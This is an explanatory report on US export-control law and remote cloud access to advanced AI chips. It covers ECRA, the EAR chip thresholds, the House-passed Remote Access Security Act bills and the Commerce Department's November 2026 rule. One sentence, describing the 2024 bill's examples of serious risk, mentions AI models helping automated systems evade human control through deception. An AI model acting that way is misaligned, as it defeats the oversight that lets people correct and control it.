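# Extending US export-control law to remote cloud access to controlled AI chips

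## What US export controls cover and where rented computing power falls

US export controls require a government license before certain goods, software or technical information can leave the United States or pass between users abroad. Since October 2022 they have covered the advanced processors used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, so anyone shipping such a chip to China needs a license. But cloud providers also rent out processors over the internet, so an engineer in Shanghai can run software on a server in Malaysia or Virginia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the controls, does not clearly treat this remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024 and again in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department regulate it. In November 2026 the department issued a rule under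 its existing powers that covers part of the same conduct.

### BIS, ECRA and the EAR

The statutes governing US exports include the Arms Export Control Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the 2018 export-control law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles civilian goods and "dual-use" items, which have civilian applications as well as military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones.

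BIS draws its main authority from ECRA, which became law on August 13, 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization act. ECRA sets the limits of what BIS may regulate, and within those limits BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that exporters follow. BIS can quickly amend the EAR to close a gap in them, because ECRA exempts BIS's rules from the usual requirement of advance notice and public comment, but only Congress can close a gap in ECRA itself.

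Congress's policy statement in the U.S. Code (2020) allows BIS to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for national security and foreign policy, and only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy. According to the statement, controls that the United States imposes alone on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to everything inside the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, foreign-made items with enough US content, and certain foreign products that derive directly from US technology or software, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client guide *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The last category is important for AI chips because most are made outside the United States. A chip that a Taiwanese foundry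 makes for an American designer can need a US license even if it never enters the United States.

### How a license requirement works

Before shipping an item, an exporter has to determine what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

BIS's Commerce Control List gives each listed item a classification number. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and computers that contain them are 4A090. Each entry states why BIS controls the item and for which destinations. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the important one here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China. The rules list Macau separately but generally treat it like China.

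An export can require a license because of its recipient, even when the destination alone would not trigger the requirement. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and organizations to which exporters may not send specified items without a license. Finally, end-use controls require a license based on what someone will do with the item, and they usually depend on what the exporter knows. Under the chip rules, for example, an exporter needs a license for covered items that it knows will go into a supercomputer in China, even if the same items would not otherwise need one.

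If any of these conditions triggers a license requirement and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS for a license. The regulations specify whether BIS will review the application with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which in practice is close to a ban. A license can include conditions on how the recipient uses the item.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

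These controls apply only when one of three events defined in ECRA occurs. An export is "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States". A reexport is the shipment or transmission of the item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is "a change in the end-use or end user of the item" within one foreign country.

The definitions of export and reexport also cover the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. Foreign persons are people who are not US citizens, permanent residents or protected individuals such as refugees, and companies that are neither incorporated nor organized to do business in the United States. A Chinese engineer who reads controlled blueprints in a California office has therefore received an export. But ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A chip is a commodity, and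 someone who runs a program on a distant chip learns next to nothing about how to build one. BIS's 2023 chip rule also exempted releases of technology and source code to foreign persons from its license requirements.

The U.S. Code defines export and reexport using the word "includes" before a list of acts, which leaves some room to argue that other acts count too. It defines in-country transfer using the word "means", which limits the term to a change of end use or end user. ECRA separately provides for control of specific activities of US persons, wherever they are, whether or not any item moves.

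### Which chips need a license, and why

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that set the current chip thresholds. It argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance. BIS also said that AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of all of these, and that China seeks such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Because the concern is with what the computing power produces, the chip's location later came to look like an incomplete test.

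The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). The basic operation of AI computing is the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula includes the 2 because chip makers' data sheets count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. Multiplying the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits therefore gives the TPP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

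Multiplying by bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so without this correction a maker could choose whichever format gave a favorable figure. In BIS's example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits scores 4,800 in both formats. If a chip's formats yield different scores, the highest counts. The score uses only "dense" speeds, not the higher speeds that makers advertise for calculations in which the chip skips zeros.

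BIS uses both TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuitry in square millimeters. The density test covers smaller chips with high computing power for their size, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. The 2023 thresholds are as follows.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
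| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H100's score is more than three times the first threshold. The entry does not cover chips under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as many gaming processors.

For chips above these thresholds, the 2023 rule required a license for shipments to D:5 countries and to two further groups that raise security or missile-proliferation concerns, with an exception for close partners. BIS would review applications for China with a presumption of denial. Under the original 2022 controls, a Chinese company could get around the country list by setting up a subsidiary in an unlisted country and having chips delivered there. The 2023 rule closed this gap by adding a headquarters test for chip sales. It required a license for shipments to any country if the recipient or its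 ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The regulation's example is a cloud or data-server provider that is headquartered in China and operates abroad.

In 2025 and 2026, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied, because BIS had stopped enforcing a broader worldwide licensing scheme known as the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that BIS said on May 31, 2026 that the test remained in effect.

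The United States has loosened its export policy toward China for some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP under 21,000, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a license, and one of its conditions, in the rule text filed with the Federal Register, requires the Chinese recipient to screen its own customers rigorously so that no prohibited party gets remote access to the chips. The bureau therefore had at least one way to restrict remote access before November 2026, but only where a shipment already needed a license.

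### How companies rent computing power

Customers rent chips through an online account or, for large quantities, a negotiated contract. Providers bill by the hour for each chip or reserve a block of chips for one customer for months or years. The provider owns the hardware, keeps it in its own racks throughout the rental, supplies power and cooling, and connects the servers into clusters. The customer gets access to either a virtual machine, which is a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer, or "bare metal", meaning the whole server. The customer's engineers log in over an encrypted connection, load their own programs and data, start the job and download the results. For an AI developer, the result is usually a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

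The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS). JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules* describes it as running software and storing data on rented servers without paying directly to maintain and operate them. The customer decides what software to run, so it can train a new model from scratch. It is in nearly the same position as an owner, except that the provider can cut off its access.

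Other cloud services give the customer less control. With a managed platform, the provider also supplies the operating system and the tools for training or running models, and the customer brings its data and perhaps its own code. With hosted software, often called software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as an accounting package, through a browser. BIS said in a 2014 advisory opinion, summarized by Latham & Watkins, that using software this way involves no export of the software as long as the user does not download it.

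Querying a hosted AI model is a variant of using hosted software. The customer sends a question or a document, and the provider's model processes it on the provider's chips and returns an answer. The customer does not choose the hardware, often does not know what it is, and does not receive the model's weights. The customer cannot train its own large model this way, although some providers let customers adjust an existing model, and a developer can collect a model's answers to train another.

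A controlled chip does work for a distant user in all of these cases. Read literally, "remote access" could cover both a ten-thousand-chip training run and a single question to a chatbot, so a law's effect depends heavily on how it distinguishes the two.

### A Chinese company rents in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese AI developer wants to use a thousand H100s in mid-2024. If it orders them for a data center in Shanghai, the seller needs a license to export a 3A090 item to a D:5 country, which BIS will presumably refuse. If the developer has them delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia, the headquarters test leads to the same outcome.

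Now suppose that a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent orders the thousand chips for its own commercial data center. The chips are still classified under 3A090, but Malaysia was not among the destinations that required a license in 2024. The buyer is headquartered in Malaysia and is not on the Entity List. The supercomputer control does not apply because it covers only machines in Macau or a D:5 country. The seller can therefore ship the chips without a license.

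A few weeks later the Chinese developer rents all thousand chips. Its engineers in Shanghai log in, upload their code and data, train a model for two months and download the weights. Renting gives them much the same use of the chips as having them on site.

On the traditional reading of ECRA, the rental does not require a license. It is neither an export nor a reexport, because the chips reached Malaysia in an earlier, lawful sale and remain there. The Malaysian company still owns and operates the chips and uses them to sell computing time, as it intended when it bought them, so on this reading the end user and end use have not changed either. During the rental, only the developer's code and data enter Malaysia, and only its finished model leaves. BIS told cloud providers as early as 2009 that they are not the exporters of data that customers produce on rented machines.

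This reasoning is weakest on the in-country transfer. One can argue that the developer in Shanghai has become the true end user of the chips, or that serving a Chinese customer on this scale is a new end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a version of that argument in its November 2026 rule, which requires a license when a data center abroad begins to supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The same rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also changed the first step of the example by adding Malaysia, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to the destinations for which these chips need a license. Chips going to US-headquartered companies are exempt if whoever ships or transfers them meets reporting requirements.

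The developer could also have rented its chips in Virginia. The traditional law has even less basis to apply there, since chips that an American provider installs in the United States never leave the country. Latham & Watkins note that the chip controls generally left Chinese users free to access processors remotely, both in the United States and in countries where shipments needed no license.

*US Expands October 7 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), by the law firm Covington, notes that BIS's October 2023 rule put no restrictions on IaaS providers but sought public comment on regulating them. BIS asked whether providers could tell that a customer was developing a large "dual-use" AI model, and what rules would address the security concern with the least disruption to their business. A proposal three months later called for US providers and their foreign resellers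 to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. It was based on executive orders about malicious cyber activity and AI rather than on export-control law, and it would leave rentals lawful without a license.

### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

- **October 7, 2022:** BIS's first controls on advanced AI chips for China begin to take effect, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
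- **November 17, 2023:** The revised thresholds and the headquarters test for chip sales take effect.
- **January 29, 2024:** The Commerce Department proposes customer-identification rules for IaaS providers.
- **September 9, 2024:** The House passes the first Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152, which then stalls in the Senate.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips.
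- **April 2025:** Representative Mike Lawler reintroduces the Remote Access Security Act as H.R. 2683.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **December 2025:** Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduce a companion bill, S. 3519.
- **January 12, 2026:** The House passes H.R. 2683 by 369 votes to 22.
- **January 15, 2026:** BIS publishes its case-by-case review policy for H200-class chips bound for China.
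- **May 31, 2026:** BIS confirms that the headquarters test remains in force.
- **November 19, 2026:** BIS's rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **December 2026:** The November rule remains open for public comment, until January 19, 2027, and H.R. 2683 has not become law.

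## What the two House-passed bills would change

The two House bills would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Each bill defines "remote access" and inserts the term into parts of ECRA. H.R. 8152, the House's *Remote Access Security Act* of September 2024, applied only to items on BIS's Commerce Control List and gave examples of harmful uses. H.R. 2683, the House's *Remote Access Security Act* of January 2026, omits both the limit and the examples and leaves more to the Secretary of Commerce. The Senate has passed neither bill, but in early December 2026 congressional leaders planned to include remote-access language in the annual defense authorization bill.

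### The definition of remote access in the 2026 bill

Under the 2026 bill, remote access occurs only if all of the following are true:

1. The access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent".
2. The item is subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA.
3. The user is a foreign person.
4. The user connects through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service.
5. The user is somewhere other than where the item is.
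6. The Secretary of Commerce has determined that using the item could seriously endanger US national security or foreign policy.

The four states of mind come from American criminal law, which uses them to rank how blameworthy an act is. People act purposefully when they mean to bring about a result, and knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing. A reckless person sees a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Together the terms cover everything except blameless access. That exception is a limit, because BIS can ordinarily fine a company for an unlicensed export even if the company did not know it was breaking the rules.

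The definition does not make clear whose state of mind counts. Grammatically, the four terms describe the foreign person's access, but the cloud provider is more likely to be negligent, for instance by failing to check who a customer is. The definition also does not specify what the person must know or overlook. An engineer who rents a server logs in on purpose but may not know which chip it contains or whether BIS controls that chip. BIS would probably have to settle both points in its rules.

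ECRA uses "item" for commodities, software and technology, so the definition extends well beyond AI chips. It could cover a quantum computer, or chip-design software that a customer runs in the cloud, and it includes everyday goods that are not on the Commerce Control List. The item does not have to move, so the thousand H100s in the Malaysian data center would meet this part of the definition, as would the same chips in Virginia.

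The term "foreign person" is just as broad. It covers a French hospital and an Indian start-up as well as a laboratory in Shanghai. But a Chinese developer's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware is not a foreign person, though its engineers in Shanghai would be. The bill contains no headquarters test like the one for chip sales.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor of the bill, described the definition more narrowly, telling the House that it covered "foreign persons of concern", specifically those from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Those words are not in the text the House passed. He may have been describing an earlier draft, since the House took up the bill "as amended". BIS could still write a rule that applies only to those four countries, but the bill would not require it to.

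Any kind of network connection is enough, including a company's private line. The user and the item must be in different places, but they can be in the same country. A French student in Boston who logs in to a university's computers across town meets this part of the definition. A Chinese engineer who flies to Malaysia and works at a terminal inside the data center does not meet it during the visit.

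No use of an item counts as "remote access" under the bill until the Secretary makes the determination, so BIS has nothing to license before then. The word "could" makes the standard easy to meet. The bill does not specify whether the determination should cover a class of chips, a type of use or a single customer, and it does not require the Secretary to publish reasons. ECRA also exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary court review of agency actions, so a company that disagreed would have few ways to challenge the determination.

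### Changes to the rest of ECRA

ECRA's statement of policy, Section 1752, sets out the purposes of export controls, such as keeping items from adding significantly to another country's military potential. The bill adds remote access to this statement, so the existing limits on necessity and economic effects would apply to remote access as well.

**Authority.** Section 1753 lists what the President "shall control", a power that BIS exercises in practice. The section currently covers the movement of items and certain activities of US persons, such as work on nuclear explosive devices and missiles. The bill adds foreign persons' remote access to items under US jurisdiction. This is the bill's main new power, and most of the other amendments apply existing procedures to it.

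Section 1753 also applies controls to transfers regardless of the business arrangement, whether a sale, a joint venture or a transaction within one company. The bill extends this rule to remote access, so a Chinese company could need a license to use its own foreign subsidiary's servers, just as a paying customer could.

**Licensing powers.** Section 1754 contains the tools BIS uses most. The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access, prohibit unauthorized access, and restrict access for particular people, companies and end uses. BIS could, for example, bar companies on its Entity List from renting controlled chips.

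BIS can also notify a single company in writing that it needs a license for certain exports. The bill would let BIS do the same for gaining or providing remote access, so it could stop one large rental without first writing a general rule.

The same section bars BIS from using ECRA to restrict certain things that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects, such as books, films and other informational materials, except in defined circumstances. The bill would apply that limit to remote access too.

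**Administration.** The bill adds remote access to ECRA sections 1755 to 1757, which cover how departments share the work, how BIS handles license applications and how it helps companies comply. BIS would generally aim to decide a cloud provider's application within 30 days, and it could share information with providers about risky customers. In several places the bill also replaces "export controls" with "controls", because a rule on remote access would not necessarily involve an export.

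**Penalties.** Section 1760 makes it unlawful to violate ECRA or any rule or license under it. For each violation, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the developer in the Malaysian example paid $2 an hour for each of its thousand chips over 60 days, the rental would be worth $2.88 million, and the maximum fine for renting without a license would be $5.76 million.

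BIS can also ban a violator from exporting, and the bill would let it ban the violator from gaining remote access to controlled items or providing it to others. For a cloud company with many foreign customers, losing the right to provide access could be worse than the fine. People convicted under certain security laws can already lose their export privileges for up to ten years, and the bill would also let BIS deny them remote access to any item, or the right to provide it.

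Criminal penalties are heavier, at up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, but they apply only to people who act willfully, which generally means they knew their conduct was unlawful. Although the new definition includes negligent access, the bill specifies that nothing in the definition lowers the state of mind required for criminal liability. A careless violation could therefore lead to a fine or a ban, but not to prison.

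**Enforcement and coordination.** The remaining amendments concern section 1761, on investigations and the confidentiality of license applications, and section 1767, on coordination with other departments' controls. The bill does not amend section 1758, which requires the government to identify and control emerging technologies essential to national security. It therefore does not add remote access to one of the few parts of ECRA that direct BIS to look for new things to control.

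A separate section of the bill requires the Secretary to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees "fully and currently informed" of planned rules on remote access. The Secretary must explain, in a classified setting if necessary, the security risk, how the rule would address it and how it might affect the US economy. The bill does not require the committees' approval or a waiting period before BIS can issue the rule.

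### What the bill leaves to BIS

The 2026 bill lets BIS write rules on remote access but does not itself require a license for renting a chip. If the bill became law, the Chinese developer's rental in Malaysia would not immediately need a license under the new authority. The Secretary would first have to determine that such use could pose a serious risk and inform the two committees. BIS would then write a rule specifying which items, customers and uses need a license, or send a letter to a particular provider. The bill sets no deadline for these steps.

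The phrase "shall control" in Section 1753 sounds like a duty, but it lets the executive branch decide what to restrict and how strictly. The same phrase already applies to all exports, and BIS lets most of them go without a license. In the House debate, Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said the bill "demands that the administration act". Representative Bill Huizenga described it more accurately when he said it gives every administration "the authority and flexibility" to restrict China's access.

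There is one partial exception. ECRA directs the President to require licenses from US persons for certain dealings in nuclear explosive devices, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. The 2026 bill adds remote access to those dealings, but only where the Secretary's determination brings it within the definition. The items covered do not include AI chips.

The bill would let BIS apply its chip-shipment rules to cloud access, but BIS could also write looser rules, stricter rules or none. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, therefore overstates the bill's effect when it endorses the bill for making cloud access "subject to the same rules as a physical shipment". FDD Action also wants cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. The bill does not require this, but BIS could do so under its power to require compliance measures.

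China and AI chips appear nowhere in the bill. The sponsors spoke mainly about China, but a future Secretary could apply the same power to customers in any other country, to biotechnology software, or to a product that does not yet exist. BIS would not need to return to Congress as technology or foreign policy changed, but companies cannot tell from the bill whether their services will need licenses.

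### How the 2026 bill differs from the 2024 bill

The 2024 bill also mainly gave BIS power, but it included more guidance on how to use that power and came closer to requiring licenses directly.

| Feature | 2024 bill | 2026 bill | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Only those on the Commerce Control List | Any item under US jurisdiction | Widens |
| User's conduct | Using an item's "functions" | Gaining access to an item | Widens slightly |
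| State of mind | Not mentioned | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | Excludes blameless access |
| Serious risk | Part of the definition, with no named decision-maker | The Secretary of Commerce decides | Gives the Secretary more discretion |
| Choice of items | The President determines which warrant controls | No separate determination | Removes a step |
| Example harms | AI models, quantum computers, hacking tools | None | Removes guidance |
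| License duty for US persons | Remote access to any item in the definition | Only remote access to certain weapons and related items | Narrows |
| References to providing access | Two | Nine | Clarifies that rules can target providers |
| New purpose for controls | Offensive cyber operations | None | Narrows |
| Criminal intent | No proviso | Existing standard preserved | Adds a safeguard |
| Notice to Congress | None required | Secretary informs two committees | Adds oversight |

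Of the changes in the 2026 bill, removing the limit to items on the Commerce Control List widens it the most. Chips above the 3A090 thresholds, such as H100s, are on the list, so either bill would cover renting them. The bills differ on weaker hardware, such as a large cluster of chips that fall just below every threshold and are not on the list for any other reason. BIS could regulate the rental of that cluster directly under the 2026 bill, whereas the 2024 bill would have required it to add the chips to the list first.

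The broader scope also matches how BIS handles shipments, since its end-use controls can cover unlisted items. The 2024 bill would have given BIS no equivalent power over remote access to unlisted items, although BIS writes the list and could have extended the bill's coverage by adding items to it.

The word "functions" made the earlier definition more precise. It applied when someone used an item for its function, such as running calculations on a chip. The 2026 definition applies to "access" of any kind, and only the Secretary's determination concerns use. The two definitions usually have the same effect for rented AI chips, since customers pay for access in order to run programs. They could differ for a technician abroad who logs in only to check a server's temperature.

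The 2024 bill's first example of serious risk was training an AI model that could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier to develop or obtain, enable cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or help automated systems evade human control through deception. The other examples were access to hacking tools and to a quantum computer that could enable cyberattacks or pose other security risks.

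The AI examples closely follow the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which may help explain why the later bill omits them. The examples were only illustrations, introduced by "such as", so removing them adds little to what BIS could cover. But courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples that follow it, and these suggested that Congress was worried about dangerous capabilities rather than ordinary computing. They also mentioned training AI models but not running them. Without the examples, only the general terms "national security" and "foreign policy" define "serious risk".

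In the January 2026 debate, Baumgartner listed similar examples and added surveillance that undermines human rights. Neither these examples nor the phrase "foreign persons of concern" appears in the bill. A court might consider the remarks as evidence of what members intended, but it would give them much less weight than statutory language.

The 2026 bill covers more items than the 2024 bill but requires less of BIS, because it drops the 2024 bill's provision on licenses for US persons. That provision would have added the bill's whole definition of remote access to the section of ECRA that directs the President to require licenses for weapons-related dealings. Read literally, it would have required an American cloud provider to get a license before giving any foreign customer access to a listed item whose use might pose a serious risk. The government would have had to decide which uses met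 that description, but it would have had less freedom to leave them unregulated.

The 2026 bill also applies more clearly to cloud providers. Most amendments in the 2024 bill refer only to "remote access", which the bill defines as something the foreign person does. Only two refer to providing it, so some of the bill's penalties are hard to apply to a provider. For example, BIS could have barred a convicted person from remotely accessing items, but the provision did not mention offering access to others. The 2026 bill fills that gap. This matters because BIS can investigate and fine a provider in the United States much more easily than a customer in China.

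### Votes in the House and referral to the Senate

The 2024 bill was part of a package of China legislation that Speaker Mike Johnson led through the House, according to the law firm Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024). Akin notes that senators had introduced similar legislation. The Senate passed neither measure, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the new bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), on April 7, 2025. Its original cosponsors were two Democrats, Jasmine Crockett and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, and three other Republicans, including Rich McCormick of Georgia (not Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, the bill's Senate sponsor). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0.

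The House debated it on January 12, 2026, under suspension of the rules. This procedure, used for bills with broad support, limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments from other members and requires a two-thirds majority. Everyone who spoke supported the bill, though for different reasons. Republicans presented it as a way to stop China from getting around chip controls. Amo used part of the time to criticize President Trump for rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement and for loosening controls on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

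The presiding officer judged that the bill had passed on a voice vote, but Lawler asked for a recorded vote. The bill passed 369 to 22, according to a press release from Lawler that Capitol Releases published. The 22 opponents had not explained their objections in the debate.

The bill then went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which handles export-control legislation. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, the month before. Despite the large House majority, Lawler was trying another route by the summer.

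### The attempt to add the bill to the defense authorization act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so members often try to attach other legislation to it, as they did with ECRA. In June 2026 Lawler submitted an amendment that would have added the full text of the 2026 bill to H.R. 8800, the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

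The House did not adopt Lawler's amendment, which never came to a vote. For a bill of this size, the House Rules Committee proposes which amendments members may offer on the floor. It allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. Members could offer only the amendments on the committee's list, and Lawler's is not on it. It is not among the first 45 entries, and the rest of the list, which is alphabetical by sponsor, goes directly from Langworthy of New York to Lee of Nevada. Its absence is a poor measure of support for the policy, since 369 members had voted for the same text six months earlier.

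Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reports that the House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version, but it stalled before a full Senate vote, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In such cases, leaders of both chambers can negotiate a final text, which may include provisions that neither version contained. A remote-access provision could therefore still enter the bill, even though the House left out Lawler's amendment.

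Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described a move in July to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the defense bill. The measures needed the support of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Scott first signaled support on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

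*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the package, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also contains language on Chinese AI companies that remotely use advanced chips in overseas data centers, which Dave McCormick backed. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three measures in the package.

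Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, gave further evidence that remote access is part of the deal. In remarks his office released on December 6, he listed McCormick's export-control legislation among the measures in the defense bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He was still urging the Senate to pass the bill, so it was not yet law.

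It is unclear from Faisal's article and Banks's quoted remarks whether McCormick's language is the text of S. 3519. The House-passed definition would let BIS regulate any foreign person's access to many kinds of items, including computers inside the United States. Language limited to Chinese companies, advanced chips and overseas data centers would give BIS much less authority and might overlap with the rule BIS issued in November. Such language could also restrict access directly instead of leaving the decision to BIS.

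If the final defense bill omits remote access, the Senate can still pass H.R. 2683 on its own until the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. After that, H.R. 2683 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

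## What the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule does

While the House-passed bill waited in the Senate, BIS used its existing powers to restrict some of the same rentals. Its November 2026 rule requires a license to supply AI chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. A data center that already has its chips also needs a license before it starts providing that much. The cutoff is roughly the computing power of 758 H100s.

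The license requirement applies to the chips, and the rental service stays outside the EAR. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule considerably narrows this position but does not entirely overturn it. BIS narrowed it by tying the license requirement to an export, reexport or in-country transfer, the three events that ECRA already lets it control.

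The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not draft it. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council, which is the White House body that coordinates security policy, and the Treasury Department directed the work and wrote the text. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS still administers the rule and decides on license applications.

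The rule refers to "super intelligence" or "SI" chips where earlier rules had "AI". A footnote attributes the change to an executive order. The new term has no technical meaning and refers to the same chips that BIS already controlled.

### Earlier steps in 2025 and 2026

BIS had dealt with parts of the problem before November 2026, through guidance and license conditions.

In May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned in a policy statement that existing end-use controls could require a license in three situations: when a seller ships chips to a cloud provider that will train an AI model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, when a provider uses chips it already owns for such training, and when a US person helps with the training. But the requirement applied only to those with knowledge that the model would be used for weapons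 of mass destruction or military intelligence, so a data center in Malaysia could still rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese developer of shopping assistants.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China addressed remote access by restricting what Chinese buyers could do with the chips they received. It followed President Trump's announcement on December 8, 2025 that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Besides the TPP limit, the rule text in the Federal Register requires total memory bandwidth to be under 6,500 gigabytes per second for case-by-case review. Bandwidth matters because processors often have to wait for data from memory. Buyers must screen their remote customers only for chips licensed under this rule.

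BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad still needed a license to acquire controlled chips. But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a data center that a local company owned.

After these three measures, most commercial rentals still did not require a license. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that officials were preparing a broader restriction, which became the November rule.

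### When section 744.24 requires a license

The rule's main provision is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. It applies to data centers in any foreign country, unlike the older end-use control on supercomputers.

**Items.** Section 744.24 covers chips classified under 3A090 and computers classified under 4A090, according to Morrison Foerster. It excludes high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. It also covers related software and technology, as well as products that BIS lists mainly for another reason, such as encryption, but that also meet the AI chip thresholds. It does not cover chips below the 3A090 thresholds, regardless of how many a data center rents out.

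The rule covers customers that are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS already applied this headquarters test to buyers and has now extended it to renters, which it calls "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese developer's subsidiary is covered even if it is incorporated in Singapore or Delaware. On this point the rule goes further than the 2026 bill, which would not treat the Delaware subsidiary as a foreign person.

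The new control depends on where a data center's customers are headquartered, regardless of where abroad the data center is located. BIS aimed it at data centers in third countries. A summary accompanying Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly describes the rule as restricting sales to data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

The control applies whether the data center supplies computing power directly or indirectly. If a Singaporean reseller rents a thousand H100s from the Malaysian data center and resells the access to a developer in Shanghai, the data center still counts as supplying the developer. The rule also covers computing power supplied "to or for" a covered company, wording that appears to include a contractor that trains a model for a Chinese client.

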